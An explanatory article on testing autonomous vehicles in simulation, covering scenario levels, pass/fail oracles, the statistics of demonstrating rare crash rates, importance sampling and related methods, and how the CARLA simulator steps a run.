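# Testing autonomous vehicles in simulation: scenarios, adversarial search and rare failures

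## What is tested, and what a scenario is

In autonomous vehicles, computers do the steering, braking and watching that a human driver would otherwise do. Developers test these vehicles on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. In a simulated test, a program models a road and its traffic, the driving software controls a simulated car, and a rule marks the run as a pass or a failure. By 2021 the robotaxi company Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*).

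Simulation appeals to developers because dangerous situations are rare on real roads, and looking for them there puts other people at risk. Old evidence may also no longer apply after a software change, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, and a simulator can rerun the old tests. It is harder to establish what simulated crashes, or their absence, show about a real street, because that depends on exactly what the test contained.

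### The driving system

The driving system is the set of sensors and software that drives the car without a human. Engineers also call it the stack, or the system under test, and they call the car it controls the ego vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings and planning manoeuvres in the system's task, but not choosing the destination.

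For example, a pedestrian stands on the pavement ahead of the car, then steps into the road. In a typical system of the kind Zhong and colleagues describe, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver fresh readings, which the software combines with a detailed map to work out where the car is. Perception detects and locates the pedestrian. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, perhaps slowing a little in case she steps out, and control turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats with new readings many times a second.

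A modular system does these jobs in separate parts, while an end-to-end system is one learned model that turns sensor data into driving commands or a path. The distinction has become less clear. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems still form internal maps and lists of objects, but train everything together for the final driving behaviour.

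The difference between modular and end-to-end systems matters most to a tester after a crash. *MoDitector* (2025), a testing tool for modular systems, scores perception, prediction, planning and control separately, so a tester might learn that perception located a pedestrian correctly but prediction wrongly expected her to stay on the kerb. A jointly trained system may not have separate parts to inspect, and Guan and colleagues regard this difficulty in localising failures as the serious version of the complaint that such systems are black boxes. Modular designs also let testers bypass the cameras and give the planner a list of objects. An end-to-end system needs simulated images good enough to drive by, so its results depend more on the simulator's graphics.

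Testing the parts separately also has a drawback, because it misses how they interact. If the perception module loses a pedestrian for two frames, the result may be harmless or fatal, depending on how the prediction module handles the missing detections.

### Where the system should work, and what happens there

No current driving system works everywhere. Each is designed for certain roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which together are called its operational design domain. In its glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the British standards body BSI takes the term from the engineering standard SAE J3016. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, day and night, without snow. Automated valet parking has a much narrower domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) confines it to parking areas and caps its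 speed at 30 km/h.

A tester uses the domain to work out what kind of failure a crash is. If a car not designed for snow hits a pedestrian in a snowstorm, the first question is why it was still driving, because EU rules require the system to recognise the limits of its domain and bring the car to a safe stop when it reaches them.

Within the domain, testers work with scenarios, which describe a road, its conditions, the other road users and how they act over time. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for scenarios in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The pedestrian example fits these levels as follows.

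| Level | Form | The pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | A pedestrian steps out ahead of the car on a straight city street |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | Car speed 20–60 km/h; start distance 10–60 m; pedestrian speed 3–10 km/h |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Car speed 50 km/h; start distance 25 m; pedestrian speed 5 km/h |

The start distance here is the gap between the car's front bumper and the line the pedestrian will walk along, measured when she sets off. Everything else stays fixed. She starts 2 m to the side of the 2 m wide strip of road that the car will pass over.

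A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many, so testers have to choose which to run. One method is to test a grid of values. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, combined four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten start distances, from each side of the road, for 560 crossing scenarios. Another method is adversarial scenario search, in which an algorithm picks values to try to make the driving system fail. Coverage is the share of possible situations that the chosen runs include, and it is harder to measure than this definition suggests. Menzel and colleagues also allow a logical scenario to include the probability of each value, which is needed to estimate a crash rate rather than just list crashes.

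The choice of parameters needs as much scrutiny as the choice of values. SMIRK's pedestrians walk in a straight line at constant speed. Real pedestrians often slow, pause or stop while they judge the oncoming traffic, according to studies collected in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) models some of this behaviour with a pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s and hesitates partway across. Its three parameters are when she sets off, how far she walks before hesitating and how long she hesitates. No setting of the three parameters in the table above produces a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road, so no number of runs of that scenario will find a failure that occurs only with such pedestrians.

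Some papers divide scenarios more finely than these three levels. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists a fourth, "abstract" level, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes such as a speed. The concrete scenario in the table fixes the pedestrian's movement and the car's starting speed. It has to leave the car's later movement open so that the driving system can control it.

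### When a run counts as a failure

A test case is a scenario with criteria for passing and failing, according to the definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the standard ISO/PAS 21448. The rule that decides whether a test passes or fails is called the oracle. The simplest oracle checks for contact. *MoDitector*, for example, tracks the distance between the outline of the ego vehicle and the outlines of everything else, and records a failure if it reaches zero. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* set a threshold of 2.5 m between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre was 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its side, so this oracle counts a pedestrian 40 cm ahead of the bumper and one 1.5 m from the door as the same kind of failure.

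Most runs end without a collision, but some of them are near misses, so testers also use time to collision. This is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. A 20 m gap that closes at 10 m/s gives a time to collision of 2 s. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the EU regulation divides the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement by the car's speed. This gives a value even when the pedestrian will be safely across before the car arrives.

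Whether the car can avoid her is simple mechanics. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 m every second. Suppose the system needs 0.5 s to react and the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 14 ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 m.

The concrete scenario in the table starts at 25 m, so the car can stop with about 4 m to spare. If it starts at 18 m, the car cannot stop in time and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 km/h. At the other end of the range, the scenario doesn't test the system, because even a car with no sensors would pass. The car moves ten times as fast as the pedestrian, so it travels 40 m while she walks the 4 m needed to clear its path. If it starts at 45 m, she is out of the way before it reaches her.

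*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses "false acceptance" for a pass that the system did nothing to earn, and "false rejection" for a failure in a situation too difficult to count against it. Both can happen even in a perfect simulator. In the example, only start distances between about 21 m and 40 m distinguish a system that brakes properly from one that does not, so a pass rate averaged over the whole range of 10 m to 60 m would mostly reflect the limits the tester chose.

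The EU regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to avoid a collision when another road user enters its lane at a closing speed of 50 km/h and the time to collision is above 1.41 s, which is a gap of 19.6 m. It assumes the vehicle takes 0.1 s to begin braking and another 0.3 s to reach full braking force, then decelerates at 6 m/s². These assumptions differ from those above but give a similar result. The threshold rises with closing speed, from 0.48 s at 10 km/h to 1.64 s at 60 km/h, so the same time to collision is more dangerous at higher speeds.

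An oracle also contains a judgement about what a car can fairly be expected to do. On urban and rural roads, the European Commission requires a system driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the system only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. If a parked van had hidden the pedestrian who set off at 18 m, the car that hit her at 22 km/h would have met the requirement. For valet parking, the 2026 amendment makes no such allowance and requires the system to avoid every collision with road users who cut in or cross.

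### Open loop, closed loop and the rungs between simulator and street

In closed-loop testing, the car's actions change what happens next. In open-loop testing, the system receives a recording, and a program compares its outputs with what the human driver did. Suppose a recording shows a driver braking in good time for a pedestrian 25 m away, and the system under test would have braked 0.4 s later. In open loop, this is a modest error in position, and it never grows because the next frame still comes from the recording, where the human has already slowed the car. In closed loop, the car travels another 5.6 m before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h.

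Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that open-loop scores matched closed-loop driving performance even less closely than earlier studies had reported. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a partial exception from a team at Waymo. Within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates fell together in a regular way as data and computing power grew, but this relationship did not hold between families. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that tests built around safety-critical events also find that strong open-loop results do not carry over to closed-loop driving. Open-loop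 scores are therefore weak evidence about crashes. Closed-loop scores are also limited, because many come from a single simulator, the open-source CARLA.

Closed-loop tests form a ladder, on which each rung replaces more of the simulation with real equipment.

| Rung | What is real | The pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also physical hardware, such as the car's onboard computer | Simulated |
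| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Also the car itself, moving on an empty surface | Virtual |
| Test track | Also the surroundings that the sensors pick up | Usually a dummy |
| Public road | Everything | A person |

Different rungs test different terms of the stopping-distance sum. The half-second reaction depends partly on how fast the onboard computer runs the software, which a hardware-in-the-loop test can measure. The 7 m/s² depends on the brakes, tyres and road surface, so checking it requires a moving car. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the rungs' names are only a rough guide to which components are real, and they classify experiments by six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. According to UN News (2026), a UN regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to demonstrate safety on several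 rungs, through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

### False alarms, false confidence and the long tail

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It can make test results misleading in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality. False confidence arises when simulated conditions are easier than real ones and hide a failure that the real system has.

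One wrong number can make a simulator miss a real crash or report a false one. If the simulator assumes braking of 7 m/s² but the real road surface allows only 5 m/s², the simulated car stops before reaching a pedestrian 25 m away, while the real car needs 26.2 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. If the simulator assumes 5 m/s² and the road allows 7 m/s², it reports a crash that would never happen.

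False alarms are easier to catch than false confidence because each one comes with a concrete scenario that the tester can often rerun on a track, although engineers still spend time on a defect of the simulator. With false confidence, no scenario is flagged. The error is somewhere among the thousands of runs that passed, so finding it means checking at least a sample of those runs against reality.

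The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for a meaningful share of risk. Suppose there were 10,000 such kinds and a car met each one, on average, once in 100 million km. The car would meet one about every 10,000 km, which is roughly a year's driving for many people, and it would almost never meet the same kind twice.

Some of the tail consists of extreme values of familiar parameters, such as a pedestrian who sprints. Wider parameter ranges will include these, and under the EU regulation developers should not limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already in their databases. The rest of the tail consists of events that no parameter describes yet. A search over car speed, start distance and walking speed will not find a person lying in the road, or one carrying a mirror that shows the car an empty street, because no combination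 of those three values describes either event.

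## How much testing it takes to measure a rare failure

A car that has driven a million miles without a crash may be very safe or may have been lucky. Suppose it fails with probability p in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of n miles in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). If p were high enough to push this chance below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so a tester who has one can rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. The borderline is where

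e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a million miles without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below three per million miles, but not that it is close to zero.

### What a clean driving record proves

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

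Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. One ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A fleet with a single death can still make the demonstration, but it needs 435 million miles in total, because the death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

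Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to estimate a failure rate, rather than just set an upper limit on it, and to show that a fleet is better than human drivers.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
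| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles in the last row would give a fleet that really is 20% better than human drivers an 80% chance of proving it. A fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

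Injury and crash rates take far fewer miles to measure than death rates, and a fleet of moderate size can measure them. But a low crash rate may not imply a low death rate, since a bump in a car park may have little in common with a fatal collision at speed. Fleets can also be larger than Kalra and Paddock assumed. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. However, passengers and other road users would bear the risk during those months, and crash rates from deployed fleets come too late to inform the decision to deploy.

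### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that one unchanging system drove all n miles. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month, the fleet drives 10 million miles between releases, and after 28 months nobody has died. If each version counts as a new system, the current one has driven only 10 million miles, and the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate. Pooling all 280 million miles lowers the bound just enough to meet the human rate, but this assumes that none of the 27 updates made the car more dangerous.

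That assumption may well be right, but we can't check it from the miles. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the rate of any failures the update introduced. The old miles give an upper bound on the old version's rate, but only miles driven by the new version can bound the rate of new failures. Rerunning the old tests in a simulator helps with situations already recorded, although it gives no bound on the rate of new failures in situations nobody has recorded.

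Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a large carmaker for their open questions about testing. One was how to build safety evidence that they could reuse across rapid software updates. Five practitioners rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average for importance and urgency, below questions about testing end-to-end systems and about the credibility of simulators.

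### The cost of plain random simulation

Software can drive billions of miles in a simulator without hurting anyone. Waymo's 15 billion simulated miles exceed the 11 billion in the table, but they would count towards that total only if a single version of the software had driven them all and the simulated traffic had been dangerous exactly as often as real traffic.

Suppose a tester has such traffic and simply runs random scenarios from it. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce np failures on average, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore

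√(np) ÷ np = 1/√(np).

Measuring a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that means about 100 million runs. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 20% here, which is why Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths.

One in a million is a realistic figure, since at the human rate in the table, about two in a million one-mile drives end in a reported crash. If each run takes 10 s and a thousand simulators work in parallel, 100 million runs take 12 days, which is expensive but possible. Measuring an event as rare as a death, at one in 100 million, with the same precision takes more than three years, and the developer would have to repeat the work for the next version.

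### Importance sampling, and how it can mislead

Nearly all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling replaces them with dangerous ones and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability under a sampling scheme that the tester chooses. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x) over all the scenarios in which the system fails. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

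p = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)].

The right-hand side is an average over runs from the tester's scheme, in which each failure scores P(x) ÷ q(x) and each pass scores zero. The tester therefore adds up these weights for the failing runs and divides by the total number of runs:

estimated p = (1/n) × Σ w(x), where w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly in one encounter in 100,000, the car hits her in a tenth of those cases, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then one in a million. If the tester simulates only sudden step-outs, 10% of runs fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.00001, because sudden step-outs are 100,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality. Since the weights are equal, the relative error over n runs is √(0.9 ÷ 0.1n), which reaches 10% at n = 900. Those runs produce about 90 failures, which gives an estimated failure rate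 of 90 × 0.00001 ÷ 900, or one in a million. Plain sampling needs 100 million runs for the same precision.

Methods that only search for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, do not apply these weights, so they list failures without estimating how often they occur.

An ideal scheme would generate only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can build this scheme without already knowing p. In practice, testers have to guess where the failures are, and a wrong guess can be hard to notice.

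Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who stop halfway across the road, and that these collisions are as common as the others, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The tester, who has not thought of this case, simulates 900 sudden step-outs and again gets one in a million with a standard error of 10%. With 90,000 runs the standard error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true rate. The standard error reflects only how much the sampled runs vary, and none of them includes a pedestrian who stops halfway.

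For an unbiased estimate, q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure can really happen, but meeting this condition barely helps here. Suppose the tester gives hesitating pedestrians one run in 10,000. Among 900 runs, the chance of even one collision with such a pedestrian is below 1%, so the tester will almost always report half the true rate. If one does occur, its weight is 0.1, which is 10,000 times that of each other collision, and the estimate jumps to more than 50 times the true rate. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer usually runs the campaign once.

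In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of failure in a simulator while testing a simple automated car in highway overtaking manoeuvres. They used a surrogate, a stand-in model of the car, to predict which manoeuvres by the surrounding traffic would be dangerous. When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the real car, the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one, because the method rarely tested situations in which the surrogate avoided a crash. Combining three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious styles fixed the problem for all three cars in the study, and cut the runs needed for the first car from 123 million to 4.5 million.

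Yang and colleagues knew that the first estimate was wrong because they could also use plain sampling on a fast model. Developers testing a full driving system usually can't do this, which is why they use importance sampling. Their remedy also requires at least one surrogate to be unsafe in every situation where the real system is unsafe, and nobody can confirm this for failures that haven't been seen.

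### Reaching a rare event in steps

Subset simulation needs less knowledge in advance of where the failures are. A collision may be one in a million, but perhaps one run in ten has a time to collision below 4 s at some point, and one in ten of those falls below 2.5 s, and so on down to contact. The probability of a collision is the product of these steps:

p = P(below 4 s) × P(below 2.5 s, given below 4 s) × … × P(contact, given the last threshold).

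A tester can estimate a probability of one in a million in six steps of one in ten, without having to wait for anything rarer than one in ten at any step. The tester first runs a batch of random scenarios and keeps the most dangerous tenth, which sets the threshold. The next batch consists of small changes to the scenarios kept, such as a pedestrian who sets off 20 cm closer to the car. The tester rejects a change if the new run is less dangerous than the threshold, and sometimes also if the changed scenario is less common in real traffic than the original, which keeps the batch in proportion to real traffic. The most dangerous tenth of the new batch then sets the next threshold.

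If all the runs were independent, each step would add 9/N to the squared relative error, where N is the number of runs per step. With six steps, a 10% relative error would require 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total. The actual number is higher because each run is a variation on an earlier one.

This method too can miss a whole class of failures. If half of the collisions happen when low sun and a wet road together blind the camera, and this combination is very rare, the first batch will probably not contain it. The method will then keep only sudden step-outs, and small changes to those will not produce low sun and a wet road. Applications to driving are recent. Song and colleagues list one from 2025, by Ji and colleagues, which starts from recorded car-following data and appears to use subset simulation.

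O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which combines staged thresholds with importance weights. In each round, they ran a batch of simulations, picked the most dangerous, and shifted the sampling scheme towards similar scenarios. After the last round, they ran new simulations using the final scheme and weighted the results.

They simulated a 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the ego vehicle and five other cars. They varied the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside the neural network that drove the other cars. They trained this network to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic. They tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar and an end-to-end system that also used camera images. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, which was 0.14 s in the strictest test.

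For the lidar system at that threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, plain sampling gave 20 ± 14, based on two dangerous runs, and the cross-entropy method gave a more precise 19.8 ± 8.9. The cross-entropy method also needed 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn its sampling scheme. Plain sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5. For the camera system, the learning took only 20,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, 50,000 weighted runs gave 59 ± 18 per million and 50,000 plain runs gave 113 ± 46.

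The weighted estimates were lower than the best plain estimates in seven of the study's eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This may be chance, since the thresholds within each experiment share the same runs, which makes the comparisons closer to two independent observations than eight. The same pattern would also appear if the learned scheme was missing some of the dangerous scenarios.

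The scheme learned to box the ego vehicle in and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%. Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because the program measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which is closer to the sides than to the bumpers.

### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling becomes harder as scenarios get longer and busier. The weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each random choice that the tester has altered. If each altered choice multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, then 10 choices multiply it by 2.6 and 100 choices by almost 14,000. A few very large weights then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022) say in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this exponential growth is why most such methods had handled only short scenes with a few road users. The overtaking scenario of Yang and colleagues has more than 1,400 variables,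 though it lasts only 20 s and involves three vehicles.

One answer is to have a neural network learn which choices to alter, but it has few examples to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this combination of rare events and many variables the curse of rarity. Most of the data contain almost no information about the rare events. A network learns by adjusting itself after each batch of data, and if only one moment in a million is informative, noise from the rest obscures the useful signal. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that learning from all the data makes the adjustments at least a million times as noisy, measured by their variance, as learning from the critical moments alone. The problem also gets worse as the car gets safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

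Liu and Feng argue that the difficulty comes from rarity, whether or not the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. This seems right for measuring the rate of one known kind of failure, but less right for a car that faces 10,000 kinds of rare situation, because the number of kinds affects the chance of meeting one that no test included.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to overcome the curse. In its simulator, the surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time, but at critical moments a trained network may make a selected car do something dangerous, such as cutting in. At all other moments, the natural and altered probabilities are equal, so those moments multiply the weight by one and add no noise. The network learns only from critical moments. In the basic highway experiment,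 this removed 99.78% of the time steps from its training data.

Feng and colleagues counted the tests needed for a 90% interval of ±30%, which plain sampling reaches after about 30 crashes.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
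| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The two-lane experiment is the most convincing because Feng and colleagues also measured the crash rate with plain tests. The simulated car crashed about 37 times in 234 million of these, a rate of 1.58 per 10 million. In 3.15 million tests with the trained traffic, it crashed about 10,000 times, and after weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. The types and severities of the crashes matched too. The same trained traffic also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, so a developer might be able to reuse it for several versions of a car.

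The track results have no such check. They come from vehicle-in-the-loop tests of a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware. The figure of 25 million tests is calculated, since nobody can drive a real car through that many. To reach that precision in 156 tests, the sedan must have hit virtual cars at least about 25 times.

Feng and colleagues also report a variant in which the network learned from traffic it was controlling. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. They could tell because they had the 234 million plain tests to compare it with.

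*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test with the same structure, which picks out the most critical surrounding vehicle and alters its behaviour. The test scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. A cut-in with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and a 50% chance of a crash scores 50 times as high as hard braking with a probability of 1 in 100 and a crash chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving that stands in for the automated car. This is a sensible default when the tester knows nothing about the car, but it carries the risk that Yang and colleagues demonstrated. A human driver would easily avoid a stationary fire engine, so that situation will get a low score even if the automated car fails to recognise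 the fire engine.

### Whether the traffic model has the right odds

All of these methods need P(x), the probability of a scenario in real traffic. Testers get it from a model of traffic, so any error in the model carries over into the result. In the pedestrian example, the weight of 0.00001 is the share of encounters in which somebody steps out suddenly. If the true share is three in 100,000, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. More runs will not reveal this error, because they all use the same weight. Feng and colleagues call an estimate "unbiased" if it has the same expected result as plain sampling from their traffic model, so an unbiased estimate can still differ from the failure rate in real traffic.

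Estimating the frequency of a one-in-100,000 behaviour to within 10% takes about 100 recorded cases, and therefore about 10 million recorded encounters in real traffic. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed, but not the amount of real traffic that somebody has to observe.

Feng and colleagues argue that results in their simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because they built the traffic entirely from naturalistic driving data. This is reasonable for ordinary behaviour, but for rare behaviour the model has to extrapolate. It treats each manoeuvre as depending only on the vehicles' current positions and speeds, and calculates the probability of a long sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

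This can go badly wrong when mistakes cluster. Suppose drivers make a certain mistake at 1 in 100 opportunities. If mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen once in a million. Now suppose all the mistakes come from the 2% of drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and these drivers make one at every second opportunity on average. The overall rate is still 1 in 100, but three in a row now happen 2,500 times in a million. A model based only on positions and speeds can't directly distinguish the two cases. A drunk driver's car may already be in an odd position, which would give the model some of the missing information, but there is no clear reason to expect that to correct the error completely.

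O'Kelly and colleagues say their estimated probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate real road conditions and driver behaviour. In their experiment, they used a formula to set the distribution of starting conditions. The other cars' starting speeds, for example, follow a bell-like curve between 10 and 20 m/s (36 and 72 km/h), so no run begins with one of them stationary or doing 120 km/h. The danger rate of 12 per million therefore depends partly on that formula.

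Driving datasets also often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. They tried to fill this gap with a theory of how people make decisions with limited information and attention, which substitutes an assumption about psychology for the missing data. Commonly used simulators take a cruder approach. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular platforms such as CARLA and SUMO typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recordings, and that such rules do poorly at reproducing the full range of individual driving behaviour.

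Real crashes are another source of rare behaviour. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a tool that retrieves crashes resembling the current traffic situation and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the dangerous behaviour more realistic. It is less clear that the simulated drivers will behave this way as often as real drivers do, because crash records leave out the times when drivers did the same thing without crashing.

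Some of this difficulty is specific to traffic, because no one can compute the probability that a stranger will step off a kerb. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies rare events that come from the randomness in an AI agent's own actions. The tester can compute the natural probabilities of those actions from the agent itself. The paper evaluates its form of importance sampling on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

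*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of the dangerous region, meaning how much of the space of possible scenarios is unsafe, without using scenario probabilities. This requires no traffic model, but it counts common and rare scenarios equally. A car that fails when pedestrians set off between 20 and 25 m away would score better than one that fails between 50 and 60 m, even if pedestrians nearly always set off at the shorter distance.

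It may be better to report the two parts of the estimate separately. In the pedestrian example, the car fails in a tenth of sudden step-outs, a figure that comes from the simulator and does not depend on how often people step out. The frequency of step-outs, one in 100,000, comes from observing streets and will differ between a school road and a motorway. If that frequency is wrong, the tester can correct the failure rate without running new simulations.

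## How driving simulators work and what benchmarks on them show

How often a simulated car hits pedestrians who step out suddenly depends on how the simulator draws the pedestrian, how it moves the surrounding traffic and how hard it lets the car brake. Simulators differ in all three, and some don't simulate cameras, so the choice of simulator limits which failures a tester can find.

### One step in CARLA

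CARLA is the open-source simulator used in most academic work on closed-loop driving. The Computer Vision Center at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona develops it. It runs on the Unreal game engine and has two parts, according to the *Foundations* page of its documentation. A server runs the simulated world, and a client, usually a Python script that the tester writes, sends it instructions.

The state of the world includes the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, the traffic lights, the weather and the height of the sun. A typical step covers 0.05 s and goes as follows.

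1. The server renders an image for each simulated camera from the car's current position and calculates what the lidar would measure. The client collects these readings.
2. The driving system processes the readings and returns a steering, throttle or brake command.
3. CARLA's Traffic Manager module works out commands for the other cars.
4. The client signals that it is ready. The server applies the commands and moves the world forward by 0.05 s, calculating the physics in smaller substeps of at most 0.01 s because longer ones make the vehicles' motion inaccurate.
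5. The new positions and speeds become the next state, and the oracle checks them for a collision.

At 50 km/h, the car in the pedestrian example moves about 70 cm per step. It needs 10 steps to react and about 40 more to stop.

CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* describes a synchronous mode in which the server waits for the client's signal before every step. This makes runs orderly, but it can also make the car seem to react faster than it really would. If the driving software needs 0.2 s to process a frame, no simulated time passes during the processing. Unless the tester adds the delay back in, a simulated car travelling at 14 m/s stops 2.8 m shorter than a real one with the same computer. In the asynchronous mode, which is the default, the server doesn't wait, so the delay depends on the speed of the tester's machine.

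To repeat a run exactly, the tester has to use synchronous mode with a fixed time step, reload the world before each run, send commands in batches so that none get lost, and give the Traffic Manager the same random seed. Without these precautions, a crash may not recur when an engineer reruns the scenario to find the cause.

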